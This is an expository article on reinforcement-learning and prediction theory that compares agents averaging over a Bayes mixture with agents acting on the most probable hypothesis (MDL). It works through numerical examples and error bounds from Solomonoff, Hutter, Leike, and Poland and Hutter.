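# Averaging over hypotheses or acting on the most probable one: when an agent can act well without knowing which environment it is in

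## The problem and the two strategies

Decision theory and learning theory both study how an agent should act when it does not know which environment it is in. The agent repeatedly acts, observes what follows and receives some reward. It has a list of environments that it considers possible, with a probability for each. It can plan with the probability-weighted average of the whole list, or it can pick the most probable environment and act as if that one were real. The better strategy depends on how much reward the agent gives up by acting, how much it learns from the results and how much time is left.

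Most of the vocabulary comes from general reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from reward in almost any kind of environment. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets it out in full.

### Environments, beliefs and rewards

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history h of everything the agent has done and seen so far. Because the rule may depend on the whole history, an action on the first day can affect observations and rewards on the thousandth. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history.

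The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent considers possible. Each hypothesis ν has a prior probability w(ν), its weight before any evidence. Evidence changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), where ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability of the observations and rewards in h if ν is true and the agent takes the actions recorded in h. The sum runs over all hypotheses. The result, w(ν | h), is the posterior probability of ν, and the weighted average ξ is the Bayes mixture.

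An agent faces a machine with one lever, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has three hypotheses about how often the reward is 1. It pulls the lever once and gets 0.

| Hypothesis | Chance that a pull pays | Prior | Prior × chance of a blank | Posterior | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 3.32 bits |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 2.74 bits |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 2.64 bits |

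(The code lengths are used later.) The three products add up to 0.41, which is ξ(h), the probability, before the pull, that it would give a blank. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives the posterior. After a single blank, the most probable hypothesis is the lowest-paying one instead of the highest-paying one, and even it has less than two fifths of the probability.

To compare policies the agent needs a measure of how good they are. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the reward that the agent can expect from now on if it follows π there, with later rewards counting for less. Under the most common scheme, geometric discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a constant γ below 1:

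V(π, ν | h) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range. Discounting also determines how far ahead it makes sense to plan. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the discounted reward, say 95 per cent. It is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 for γ = 0.99. If the weight of a reward instead falls as the inverse square of its date, the effective horizon grows with the agent's age t and is about 19t steps.

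### The agents

The mixture agent follows the policy with the highest value under the Bayes mixture, that is, the π that maximises V(π, ξ | h). For this to make sense the mixture has to be an environment in its own right. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove that it is, in about one line: one can sum over observations and over hypotheses in either order. The value of a policy in the mixture is then an average of its values under the hypotheses, as Leike shows:

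V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h)

The agent must choose one policy for every hypothesis, but that policy can respond to what the agent sees. The agent can therefore compare a plan such as "pull once more, and stop if that is a blank too" with all the others, and the plan's expected reward includes the value of what the pull would reveal. Veness and colleagues point out that an agent planning in the mixture will therefore choose to gather information whenever the information would raise expected reward.

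A policy that is optimal for the mixture is not necessarily optimal for the true environment, a distinction that *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) draws for its own Bayesian agent. Early in learning, the mixture agent typically has a lower value than an agent that knew the true environment from the start, according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That gap comes from not knowing the environment, so it is not evidence against averaging.

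The posterior mode, also called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) hypothesis, is the hypothesis with the highest probability after the evidence. The posterior-mode agent finds the hypothesis ν̂ that maximises w(ν | h), follows the policy π that maximises V(π, ν̂ | h), and chooses ν̂ again after each observation. While planning, it ignores every other hypothesis, even one that is almost as probable. It also has no reason to test ν̂, because it plans as if ν̂ were true.

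There is a cheaper kind of averaging that is easy to confuse with the mixture agent. Frozen-belief averaging chooses the act that is best on average under present beliefs and ignores what the act would teach:

a = the act that maximises Σ w(ν | h) · Q(ν, a)

where Q(ν, a) is the value, in ν, of doing a now and acting optimally for ν afterwards. Guedes and Haeusler (2026), in *The Free Inference Dimension*, study an agent of this type and describe it as the Bayes-adaptive control rule, which is too generous. The formula treats all uncertainty as gone after one step, whichever act the agent takes, so no act earns anything for reducing it. Leike's inequalities show the same thing from another side: the average of the best values under each hypothesis is an upper limit on what any single policy can get from the mixture, and usually no policy reaches it.

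Another version holds the weights fixed while planning, updates them after acting, and plans again. *EUBRL* (2025) uses this "mean MDP" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which what comes next depends only on the current state and act). It does so because the agent might come to hold so many different beliefs that full planning over them is typically intractable.

These rules lead to different actions if the machine also has a button that always pays 0.40 and gives no information about the lever. After the blank, the lever's average chance of paying is about 0.46, so an agent using either kind of averaging pulls the lever. The posterior-mode agent acts on C, under which a pull is worth 0.20, so it presses the button. It will keep pressing the button forever, because the payouts can't change its beliefs about the lever.

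If the button gives a reward of 0.50 instead, frozen-belief averaging presses it too. The mixture agent's choice depends on the number of rounds left. With two rounds and no discounting, it presses the button, because pressing twice brings 1.00 and pulling the lever first brings an expected 0.99. With three rounds, it pulls the lever first, which brings an expected 1.53 against 1.50 for pressing every time, because it can pull again if the lever gives a reward and switch to the button if it doesn't.

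### Why the most probable hypothesis is the shortest description

Much of the literature on the posterior mode is published under the name minimum description length (MDL). The principle is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the hypothesis and data together. This is the same as choosing the posterior mode, up to a change of units.

An efficient code spends few bits on likely messages and many on unlikely ones: a message of probability p costs about −log₂ p bits. An agent can describe its history in two parts. It names a hypothesis, at a cost of −log₂ w(ν) bits, and then spells out the data in the code that suits this hypothesis, at −log₂ ν(h) bits. The total is

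−log₂ w(ν) − log₂ ν(h) = −log₂ [w(ν) · ν(h)]

The hypothesis with the shortest total has the largest product w(ν) · ν(h). It also has the largest posterior, because Bayes' rule divides every hypothesis's product by the same ξ(h). In the lever example, C has the shortest total at 2.64 bits, but the next is 2.74, so the hypothesis an agent commits to can be only slightly more probable than the alternative.

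Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, state the equivalence and admit that purists would object to the name. MDL in the strict sense often uses a particular prior. A more efficient code could also save some bits, because once a hypothesis has been specified, the code only has to cover data for which that hypothesis would have been selected. They keep the name because most authors do. They also observe that posterior-mode selection is widespread in applied machine learning. Anyone who fits a model with a complexity penalty and then predicts with that model alone is doing it at least approximately. Posterior-mode selection has weaker guarantees than the mixture, with an exponentially larger bound on prediction error.

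If an environment's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program, the posterior-mode agent applies a formal version of Occam's razor. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the agent as taking the simplest probable hypothesis that the evidence has not yet refuted, and behaving optimally for it until the evidence refutes it.

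### What it means to know the environment

"The agent has learned its environment" can mean at least three things, and arguments about averaging go wrong when they slide between them.

An agent identifies its environment when its probability concentrates on the true one, μ, so that w(μ | h) approaches 1. A weaker achievement is to predict correctly what follows from its own acts. A third is to choose the act that is in fact best, whatever the agent believes. Theorists of induction have long drawn a similar distinction. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* separates predicting the next element of a sequence from inferring the process that produced it.

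A robot at a junction can choose the right action without knowing which environment it is in. It has three corridors to choose from and is unsure where the floor has holes. The last three columns of the table give the reward for taking each corridor.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole on the left only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hole in the middle only | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
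| Holes in both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The right-hand corridor is best in every row, so the robot rightly takes it. What it sees on the way is the same under all three hypotheses, so their probabilities stay at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 however many trips it makes. The robot predicts its own rewards perfectly but never learns where the holes are. The posterior-mode agent does equally well here. If both corridors have holes, it acts on a false hypothesis forever but loses no reward by doing so.

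The two strategies choose differently if the reward for the right-hand corridor is changed to 0.6 and the robot makes only one trip. The posterior-mode agent now takes the middle corridor, which gives a reward of 0.7 if the only hole is on the left, and it falls in with probability 0.6. The middle corridor's expected reward is 0.28, so the mixture agent still goes right. Taking the right-hand corridor is now a safe act, meaning one that does acceptably under every hypothesis that still has appreciable probability, although it is the best act under only one of them.

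Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, notes that the posterior may not concentrate on the truth when other hypotheses remain indistinguishable from it, but that predictions, decisions and actions can all still be good. Guedes and Haeusler report experiments in grid mazes where, up to a certain density of obstacles, their averaging agent reaches its goal without a collision while its belief stays close to uniform.

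Predicting correctly along the agent's own path is much easier than identifying the environment. Leike proves that if the true environment is in the class, then whatever policy the agent follows, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. The same holds for the posterior mode's estimate. Neither result covers actions the agent does not take. For example, the posterior-mode agent pressing the 0.40 button predicts every payment exactly, but if A is true, it forgoes an average of 0.40 per round forever.

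An agent can also choose correctly with wrong probabilities. In an example of Leike's, each bit of a sequence is 1 with probability 1/3, but a predictor believes the probability is 1/4. The best guess is 0 under either probability, so the false belief causes no extra errors.

The posterior-mode agent may never identify the true environment, even when its class contains it, as the robot with two undetected holes shows. Aslanides and colleagues write that the agent's choice converges to the true environment whenever the class contains it, which is too strong if taken literally. Separately, Leike notes that the selected hypothesis can keep changing forever.

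### The truth is on the list

These results assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class with a prior above zero. Leike calls this the realizable case, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) borrows a phrase from game theory, saying that the agent's beliefs have a "grain of truth". The assumption is needed because, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

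The assumption implies that ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h) for every history h. If the true environment μ has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the mixture ξ gives every history at least a thousandth of its true probability. The posterior of μ is also unlikely to fall far below its prior. When the agent acts in μ, the expected value of ξ(h)/μ(h) never exceeds 1, so by a standard inequality for such processes, the chance that the posterior ever drops below a tenth of the prior is at most one in ten.

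The assumption that the class contains the true environment is less restrictive when the class is larger. Hutter uses all computable probability distributions, which include every physical theory now in use, and few people would call that class narrow. The assumption is a real restriction for small classes, but good prediction doesn't always require it. Veness and colleagues show that the mixture predicts well if the class contains a good approximation to the truth.

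Suppose now that the posterior does concentrate, and the mode has probability 1 − δ. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the other hypotheses contribute at most δ to the average value of any policy. The policy that is optimal under the mode therefore falls at most δ short of the best average value under the mixture. At 99 per cent confidence, the shortfall is at most one hundredth of the largest possible value, and as δ goes to zero the two strategies coincide except where acts are nearly tied. They can differ seriously only earlier, while several hypotheses still have substantial weight, or in cases like the robot's, where the evidence that would decide between the hypotheses never arrives.

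## Predicting a sequence produced by one of many rules

When an agent only predicts, its environment is a rule for producing a sequence of symbols. The agent predicts the next symbol and then sees it, whether or not the prediction was right. Its predictions don't change the sequence, so they can't trap the agent or gain it extra information. The agent therefore gets the same data whether it averages over the rules or commits to the most probable one, and any difference between the two strategies has to come from how they use that data.

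### Deterministic rules: 10 mistakes or 1,023

Suppose there are N rules, each of which determines a whole sequence of 0s and 1s, and one of them produces the sequence the agent sees. The agent discards a rule the first time that rule gets a symbol wrong. An averaging agent can predict each symbol by a majority vote of the remaining rules. A committing agent picks one remaining rule, predicts with it until it gets a symbol wrong, and then picks another.

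Majority voting over N rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because every rule in the majority was wrong. After k mistakes, at most N/2ᵏ rules remain. The true rule is never eliminated, so N/2ᵏ is at least 1, and k is at most log₂ N. With 1,024 rules, the agent makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Following one rule at a time makes at most N − 1 mistakes, because each mistake removes at least the rule the agent was following, and after N − 1 removals only the true rule is left. With 1,024 rules, an agent can make all 1,023 mistakes. Suppose the true sequence is 1s forever, the last rule predicts exactly that, and every other rule i predicts i − 1 ones and then zeros forever. An agent that follows the rules in order errs on each of the first 1,023 symbols before it reaches the true rule. Majority voting makes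 at most one mistake on the same list. On the first symbol, 1,023 rules predict a 1 and only one predicts a 0, and the vote can go wrong only near the end, when two rules remain and they tie.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, proves the logarithmic bound on mistakes for what computer scientists call the halving algorithm, and traces forms of the idea back to a 1972 paper by Barzdin and Freivald. The setting is more general than a fixed sequence, because the learner receives an example to classify before each prediction, and an adversary may choose the examples and their order. The bound therefore doesn't show when the mistakes will come, since an adversary can repeat one easy example a million times and then switch to a hard one. Littlestone also notes that the bound still holds if the learner eliminates rules only after a mistake.

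*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) shows that an agent that always follows the simplest rule consistent with the sequence so far makes at most m − 1 mistakes if the true rule is the m-th simplest. The agent therefore loses little by committing to one rule at a time when the true rule comes early in its ordering.

The two strategies can also do equally badly. Suppose there are 1,024 rules, one for each way of filling the first ten places with 0s and 1s, and all of them continue with zeros. Each of the first ten votes is an exact tie. If the agent breaks ties in favour of 0 and the true sequence starts with ten 1s, majority voting makes its maximum of 10 mistakes. The committing agent can't make more than 10 either, because only one rule is left after ten symbols. It does worse than majority voting when a failed prediction eliminates only one rule.

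The results are similar when the priors are unequal. Each mistake of a weighted vote removes at least half of the surviving weight. That weight starts at 1 and can't fall below the weight w(μ) of the true rule μ, so the vote makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) mistakes. An agent that follows the most probable surviving rule tries only rules with a weight of at least w(μ) before it reaches μ. Since the weights sum to 1, there are at most 1/w(μ) − 1 such rules, and the agent makes at most that many mistakes. The same two expressions, a logarithm for averaging and its exponential for following the most probable rule, also appear when the rules involve chance.

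### Rules that give only probabilities

Counting mistakes makes little sense for a fair coin, since an agent that knows the coin is fair still guesses wrong half the time. The usual measure is squared error. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The total error is the expected sum of these errors over infinitely many steps.

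Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction in the 1960s, showed in 1978 that the mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w(μ)). Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give the result for any countable hypothesis class that contains the true rule. The proof has three steps:

1. The squared error at one step is at most the relative entropy, which is the expected value of ln[μ(a | x) / ξ(a | x)], where x is the history and a the next symbol.
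2. Along a sequence these logarithms add up to ln[μ(x) / ξ(x)] for the whole history, because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply.
3. The mixture ξ(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x), so the sum never exceeds ln(1/w(μ)).

With 1,024 equally weighted rules, the total expected squared error is at most 6.93, even over an infinite sequence. Because this total is finite, the error must approach zero. The expected number of steps on which a predicted probability differs from the true one by more than 0.1 is at most 6.93/0.01, or 693.

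The two main ways to predict with the posterior mode, or minimum description length (MDL), are static and dynamic. Static MDL finds the mode and uses its prediction. Dynamic MDL searches again for each possible next symbol, so it may use a different hypothesis for each. If m(x) is the largest value of w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν, dynamic MDL gives the next symbol a the value m(xa)/m(x).

In the one-lever machine, hypotheses A, B and C have scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.16 after a single blank. Static MDL picks C and gives the next pull a 0.20 chance of paying. Dynamic MDL uses the best score for each two-pull sequence, which is A's 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "blank, then pays" and C's 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128 for "blank, then blank". Dividing these by the old best score of 0.16 gives 0.50 and 0.80, which add up to 1.30, so the agent has to rescale them to 0.38 and 0.62. The mixture gives a 0.46 chance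 of paying, which is closer to dynamic MDL's 0.38 than to static MDL's 0.20. But dynamic MDL needs one search per possible symbol, and Poland and Hutter note that people use it less often for that reason.

The proven error bounds for predicting with the most probable rule are much larger than Solomonoff's bound for averaging, because they grow with 1/w(μ) rather than with its logarithm. Dynamic MDL with rescaling has a total error of at most 1/w(μ) + ln(1/w(μ)), which is 1,031 for 1,024 equally weighted rules. The bound for static MDL is 21/w(μ), or 21,504 for the same rules.

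### Where the logarithm goes

Most of the mixture's proof also works for dynamic MDL, because m(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x) as well. That part contributes ln(1/w(μ)), as before. The extra cost comes from the rescaling. At each step it adds the logarithm of the factor by which the values overshoot 1, which was 1.30 for the lever. Since ln u is at most u − 1, the expected addition at one step is at most

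Σ μ(x) · [Σ m(xa) − m(x)] / m(x)

where the outer sum runs over all histories x of a given length and the inner one over the next symbols a. The ratio μ(x)/m(x) can be as large as 1/w(μ), and here it multiplies the excess in the brackets instead of sitting inside a logarithm. Summed over all steps, the excesses come to at most 1, because each step's positive terms cancel the next step's negative ones. That leaves 1/w(μ). The mixture has no such cost, because its probabilities already add up to 1.

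Poland and Hutter give an example in which the error really is that large, so the bound is not just the result of a loose proof. The example uses the list of 1,024 rules from above, with equal priors. Rule i predicts i − 1 ones and then zeros, and the true rule predicts ones forever. Each symbol eliminates one more false rule, and the remaining rules all have equal posterior probability. When k rules remain, exactly one of them predicts that the next symbol is 0.

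| Predictor | Probability it gives to the next 1 | Squared error at that step | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1 − 1/k | 2/k² | 1.29 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/2 | 1/2 | 511.5 |
| Static MDL, always picking the rule about to fail | 0 | 2 | 2,046 |
| Static MDL, always picking the true rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture's total is the sum of 2/k² from k = 1,024 down to k = 2. Dynamic MDL compares only the best hypothesis for a 0 with the best for a 1, and the two score equally. The number of rules predicting each symbol has no effect, although k − 1 rules predict one symbol and only one rule predicts the other. Dynamic MDL therefore gives each symbol probability 1/2 in all 1,023 predictions.

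The result for static MDL depends entirely on how the agent breaks ties. Poland and Hutter suggest favouring the larger prior, but their bounds hold for any way of breaking ties. The bad result can also occur without ties. If the priors shrink very slightly from rule 1 down to the true rule, static MDL has to try all 1,023 false rules first.

If each of the 1,024 rules is equally likely to be the true one, dynamic MDL's total error averages about 256, so its large error in the example doesn't depend on choosing the worst possible true rule. The mixture's total error stays below 2 whichever rule is true.

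### When a large total error does little harm

The large total is much less worrying in a second example from Poland and Hutter. The agent watches a fair coin. Its N + 1 hypotheses, which all have the same prior, are the fair coin and N biased coins whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. Static MDL's total, counting only the error in the probability of heads, is at least (N − 4)/84. With 1,023 biased coins, that minimum is 12.1, while the mixture's total is at most 3.5, and the gap widens in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

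The agent repeatedly mistakes chance for bias. After n tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 1/√n. Some coin on the list has about that bias, and if the tosses so far contain too many heads, it fits them better than the fair coin does. The agent then predicts with an error of about 1/√n, or a squared error of about 1/n. The total squared error keeps growing as the sum of 1/n until the agent can rule out even the least biased coin, which takes about 4ᴺ tosses. The mixture makes a smaller error because it spreads its weight over all the coins that still fit, and most of those are much closer to fair.

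Poland and Hutter call this behaviour "tolerable in practice". The error at any one step soon becomes small and keeps shrinking, but too slowly to keep the total low. They regard the example with the 1,024 deterministic rules as critical, because the error at each step stays at one half for over a thousand steps. They suggest that total error may be the wrong measure of how fast a method learns. That seems right for most decisions, since an agent that gives a fair coin a 0.501 chance of heads will rarely act differently from one that gives it 0.5. They also report proofs by other researchers that learning is always tolerable in this sense when the observations are independent and identically distributed and the prior falls off fast enough along the list. The deterministic rules show that some condition of this kind is necessary.

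Squared error is a lenient measure of static MDL. Suppose an agent considers two coins with equal priors, one fair and one that always lands tails, and the real coin is fair. If the first toss is tails, which happens with probability one half, the always-tails coin becomes the more probable hypothesis and static MDL gives heads a probability of zero. The squared error of this prediction is at most 2. Logarithmic loss, which is −log p when an outcome the agent gave probability p occurs, is infinite if the next toss is heads.

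On any sequence, even if no hypothesis in the class produced it, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in the class by at most log(1/w(ν)). *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives this in one line from the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a sharper result for the mixture over all computer programs. A rival predictor can beat that mixture by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the mixture lacks, up to a constant.

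### Approximate averaging and approximate selection

No agent can run the mixture over all computable rules. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can produce this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence is therefore not computable, so a real agent has to approximate the mixture.

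In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study how much of the mixture's advantage remains when the mixture is only approximated. Let η be the approximation's extra logarithmic loss in bits, averaged over rules drawn from the prior. If the true rule has weight w, the total squared error is at most about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w), and the second term is unavoidable up to a constant factor. For a rule of weight 1/1,024, an extra loss of 0.01 bits doubles the bound from 11 to 22. An extra loss of one bit raises it to about 1,134, which is slightly worse than dynamic MDL's bound.

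An approximate mixture can do badly if its predictions are wrong only on histories that start with an opening to which the exact mixture assigns very low probability. These errors add almost nothing to the average error, but if the true rule is certain to produce that opening, the agent makes all of them. Li and Teng prove that the added error, averaged over the prior, is only of order η. An approximate mixture is nearly as good as the exact one for typical rules, but for rare rules it can be as bad as committing to a single rule.

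An agent that selects a single hypothesis can be imprecise in some ways but not others. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study an agent that settles for a hypothesis whose description is close to the shortest. If the description is always within C bits of the shortest, the agent's total error stays finite. The bound on that error is still of order 1/w, and it doubles with each extra bit allowed. They also construct cases that nearly reach the bound, so it can't be improved much.

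A percentage tolerance, by contrast, can make the agent's total error infinite. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the shortest description is about a million bits long, so a tolerance of 1 per cent allows 10,000 extra bits. Describing the tosses with a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time takes only about 7,250 bits more than with the fair coin, so the agent may go on using that hypothesis forever. The total error can also be infinite if the agent gives the length of the hypothesis less than full weight, because it can then choose a hypothesis that memorizes the tosses so far and predicts the next one with certainty.

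The mixture's logarithmic error bound can also fail when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before it, while the others may be anything. They prove that the sum of the universal mixture's errors on the repeated symbols can be infinite, even though the errors go to zero. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the bound they give for it is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, which makes it a power of 1/w instead of a logarithm. They don't know whether a better bound exists. These results don't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because the sequences with infinite sums have probability zero under every computable rule and so arise only when the truth is outside the class.

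### A mode that never settles

The error bounds apply to predictions, which can keep improving even if the agent never settles on a rule. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the true rule μ and another rule ν both produce almost nothing but 1s. The table gives each rule's probability of a 1 at each step, and how probable an unbroken run of 1s up to that step is under ν compared with μ.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
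|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 1 under μ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 63/64 | 63/64 |
| Chance of a 1 under ν | 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 31/32 | 31/32 | 127/128 |
| Run under ν ÷ run under μ | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

The ratio approaches 0.742, alternating between above and below it at every step. If the prior of μ is 0.742 times that of ν, the priors are about 0.43 and 0.57. As long as only 1s appear, the mode is then μ after an odd number of symbols and ν after an even number. Under μ, the probability that a 0 never appears is 0.47, and in that case the agent changes its hypothesis at every step forever. In a more elaborate example of theirs, the true rule is a fair coin and the mode keeps switching forever with a probability of at least three quarters.

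The most probable rule can stop changing and still be false. Suppose the true rule produces only 0s and has a prior of 1/8, while its only rival has a prior of 7/8 and gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The rival's probability for an unbroken run of 0s falls toward 0.289. Multiplied by its prior, this gives the rival a score that levels off at 0.253, about twice the true rule's 0.125. The agent therefore always believes the rival is more probable, and its probability for the true rule rises only to about a third. By the twentieth step, though, the two rules' predictions differ by only about one part in a million.

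Oscillation and false belief are both harmless in these examples because the competing rules come to make the same predictions. Hutter's 2009 theorem shows that this happens whenever the class of rules is countable and contains the true one. With probability 1, the total variation distance between the currently most probable rule and the true rule goes to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two rules give to any event, including events that concern the whole infinite future, such as "no 0 will ever appear again". The theorem requires no other conditions, so the observations may depend on one another, the rules may change over time, and some hypotheses may be impossible to tell apart. The corresponding result for the mixture follows directly from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962.

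For a finite class, the proof uses the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) of the probabilities that a false hypothesis ν and the true hypothesis μ assign to the history x. With probability 1 this ratio converges as the history grows. If it converges to zero, the score of ν eventually stays below that of μ, so ν is never the mode again. If it converges to anything else, a generalization of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that the predictions of ν merge with those of μ on that sequence. The mode may therefore keep switching between hypotheses, but in the long run they all predict nearly the same future. For an infinite class, Hutter combines the most complex hypotheses into a single mixture and shows that the probability of selecting any of them infinitely often can be made arbitrarily small.

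The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and there may not be one. Suppose the only hypotheses are "ones forever" and "n ones, then zeros", and the second is true. An agent that starts with the first is completely wrong about the distant future until step n + 1, and n can be any number. Averaging wouldn't reveal the truth any sooner. With equal priors, the mixture gives each of the two futures a probability of one half until the first 0 arrives.

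### What changes when acts decide the evidence

For passive prediction, these results favour averaging by a wide margin in speed and by nothing in the end. Both strategies come to predict correctly, and neither has to identify the rule. The same holds for decisions that depend on the sequence but don't affect it, such as bets on the weather. Poland and Hutter show that if each decision can cost at most 1, an agent using static MDL loses at most

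2 · √(42 · L / w(μ)) + 42 / w(μ)

more than an agent that knows the true rule and loses L in total. Since L grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds, the extra loss per round goes to zero. They add that the practical value of the bound is limited, because 1/w(μ) can be enormous.

When an agent acts, the merging theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. Leike's results on estimates of value have the same limit. Hutter warns that an agent that follows the policy with the highest estimated value often explores too little.

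Suppose that, in the example with 1,024 rules, the agent sees the next symbol only if it bets on a 1. A bet earns 1 if the symbol is a 1 and loses 1 if it is a 0, and not betting earns nothing. The true rule is still ones forever. A posterior-mode agent that starts with rule 1, zeros forever, doesn't bet, so it sees nothing and rule 1 remains the mode. When the agent saw every symbol, it could make at most 1,023 mistakes, because each mistake eliminated a rule. Now its mistakes eliminate nothing, and it misses a reward of 1 in every round. The mixture agent bets at once, since 1,023 of the 1,024 rules predict a 1.

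Averaging doesn't always help the agent, though. Suppose that it considers only "zeros forever", with a prior of 0.99, and "ones forever", with a prior of 0.01. The first bet has an expected loss of 0.98 and a one per cent chance of revealing a bet that wins in every later round. Without discounting, it is worth making only if more than 98 further rounds follow. With fewer, the mixture agent never bets, so it has zero prediction error only because it sees no symbols, and it never finds out which rule is true.

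## Two possible worlds and a safe act

An agent can be 99 per cent sure which environment it is in and still lose, on average, by acting on that belief. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) proves this using an example with two possible worlds and two acts. The agent can stay, for a reward of 0 in both worlds, or switch, for a reward of 1 in world A and a penalty in world B, which the table sets at 200.

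| World | Probability | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0 | −200 |

Switching every round is the optimal policy in A, so it is optimal with probability 0.99. But its average reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 a round, which is worse than choosing between the two acts by tossing a fair coin (−0.505) or always staying (0).

In general, however small the probability ε of world B, always switching does worse than random choice if the penalty is larger than 1/ε − 1, which is 99 here (their Proposition B.1). Random choice does better only because it switches half as often and so loses half as much, and staying beats both.

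This is consistent with the earlier bound of one hundredth at 99 per cent confidence, which was for values between 0 and 1. Rewards here span 201 units, so the bound becomes 2.01, and the actual shortfall is 1.01. Ghosh and colleagues describe the possible shortfall as arbitrarily large, which is true only because the penalty can be arbitrarily large. If the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, staying is worth 0.995 in both worlds, while switching is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, so an agent that switches risks losing 0.995 to gain 0.005.

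### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability of the posterior mode. If the mode is true, acting on it brings G more than the safe act. If the mode is false, acting on it brings L less. Acting on the mode is better on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > p* = L / (L + G)

This p* is the switch-over point. In the example it is 200/201, or about 99.5 per cent, so 99 per cent is not enough.

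Only the ratio of loss to gain matters:

| Loss for each unit of gain | Switch-over point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 200 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Equivalently, the odds on the mode must exceed L/G. At 99 per cent the odds are 99 to 1, and the agent needs more than 200 to 1. A single free observation that is slightly more than twice as probable in A as in B would close that gap. So a little outside evidence can lead an agent to switch when it would otherwise decline.

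With more than two hypotheses, L is the average loss over the hypotheses other than the mode, weighted by their probabilities. For the robot whose safe corridor gives 0.6, taking the middle corridor gains 0.1 compared with the safe one if the mode is true and loses 0.6 otherwise. The switch-over point is therefore 0.6/0.7, or about 86 per cent. The mode's probability was only 40 per cent, so the safe corridor is the better choice.

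### What a single trial is worth

The formula is for a single choice, or for a series of choices from which the agent learns nothing. Suppose now that there are T rounds and the agent sees what it is paid. One switch reveals the world, because a reward of 1 is possible only in A and a loss of 200 only in B. The agent can switch once, go on switching if that pays, and otherwise stay for the rest of the time. This plan brings T in world A and −200 in world B, so its average is

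0.99T − 2

That is −1.01 for one round, −0.02 for two and 0.97 for three. With three or more rounds, the mixture agent switches in the first round. The posterior-mode agent also does, simply because A is its most probable hypothesis. If it loses 200, the probability of A drops to zero, B becomes the mode, and the agent stays from then on. The two agents act identically in every round, and each earns an average total of 97 over 100 rounds.

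An agent that averages with frozen beliefs earns nothing, because in every round switching earns 1.01 less on average than staying. The agent that commits to the most probable world does much better, because it happens to choose the act it can learn from.

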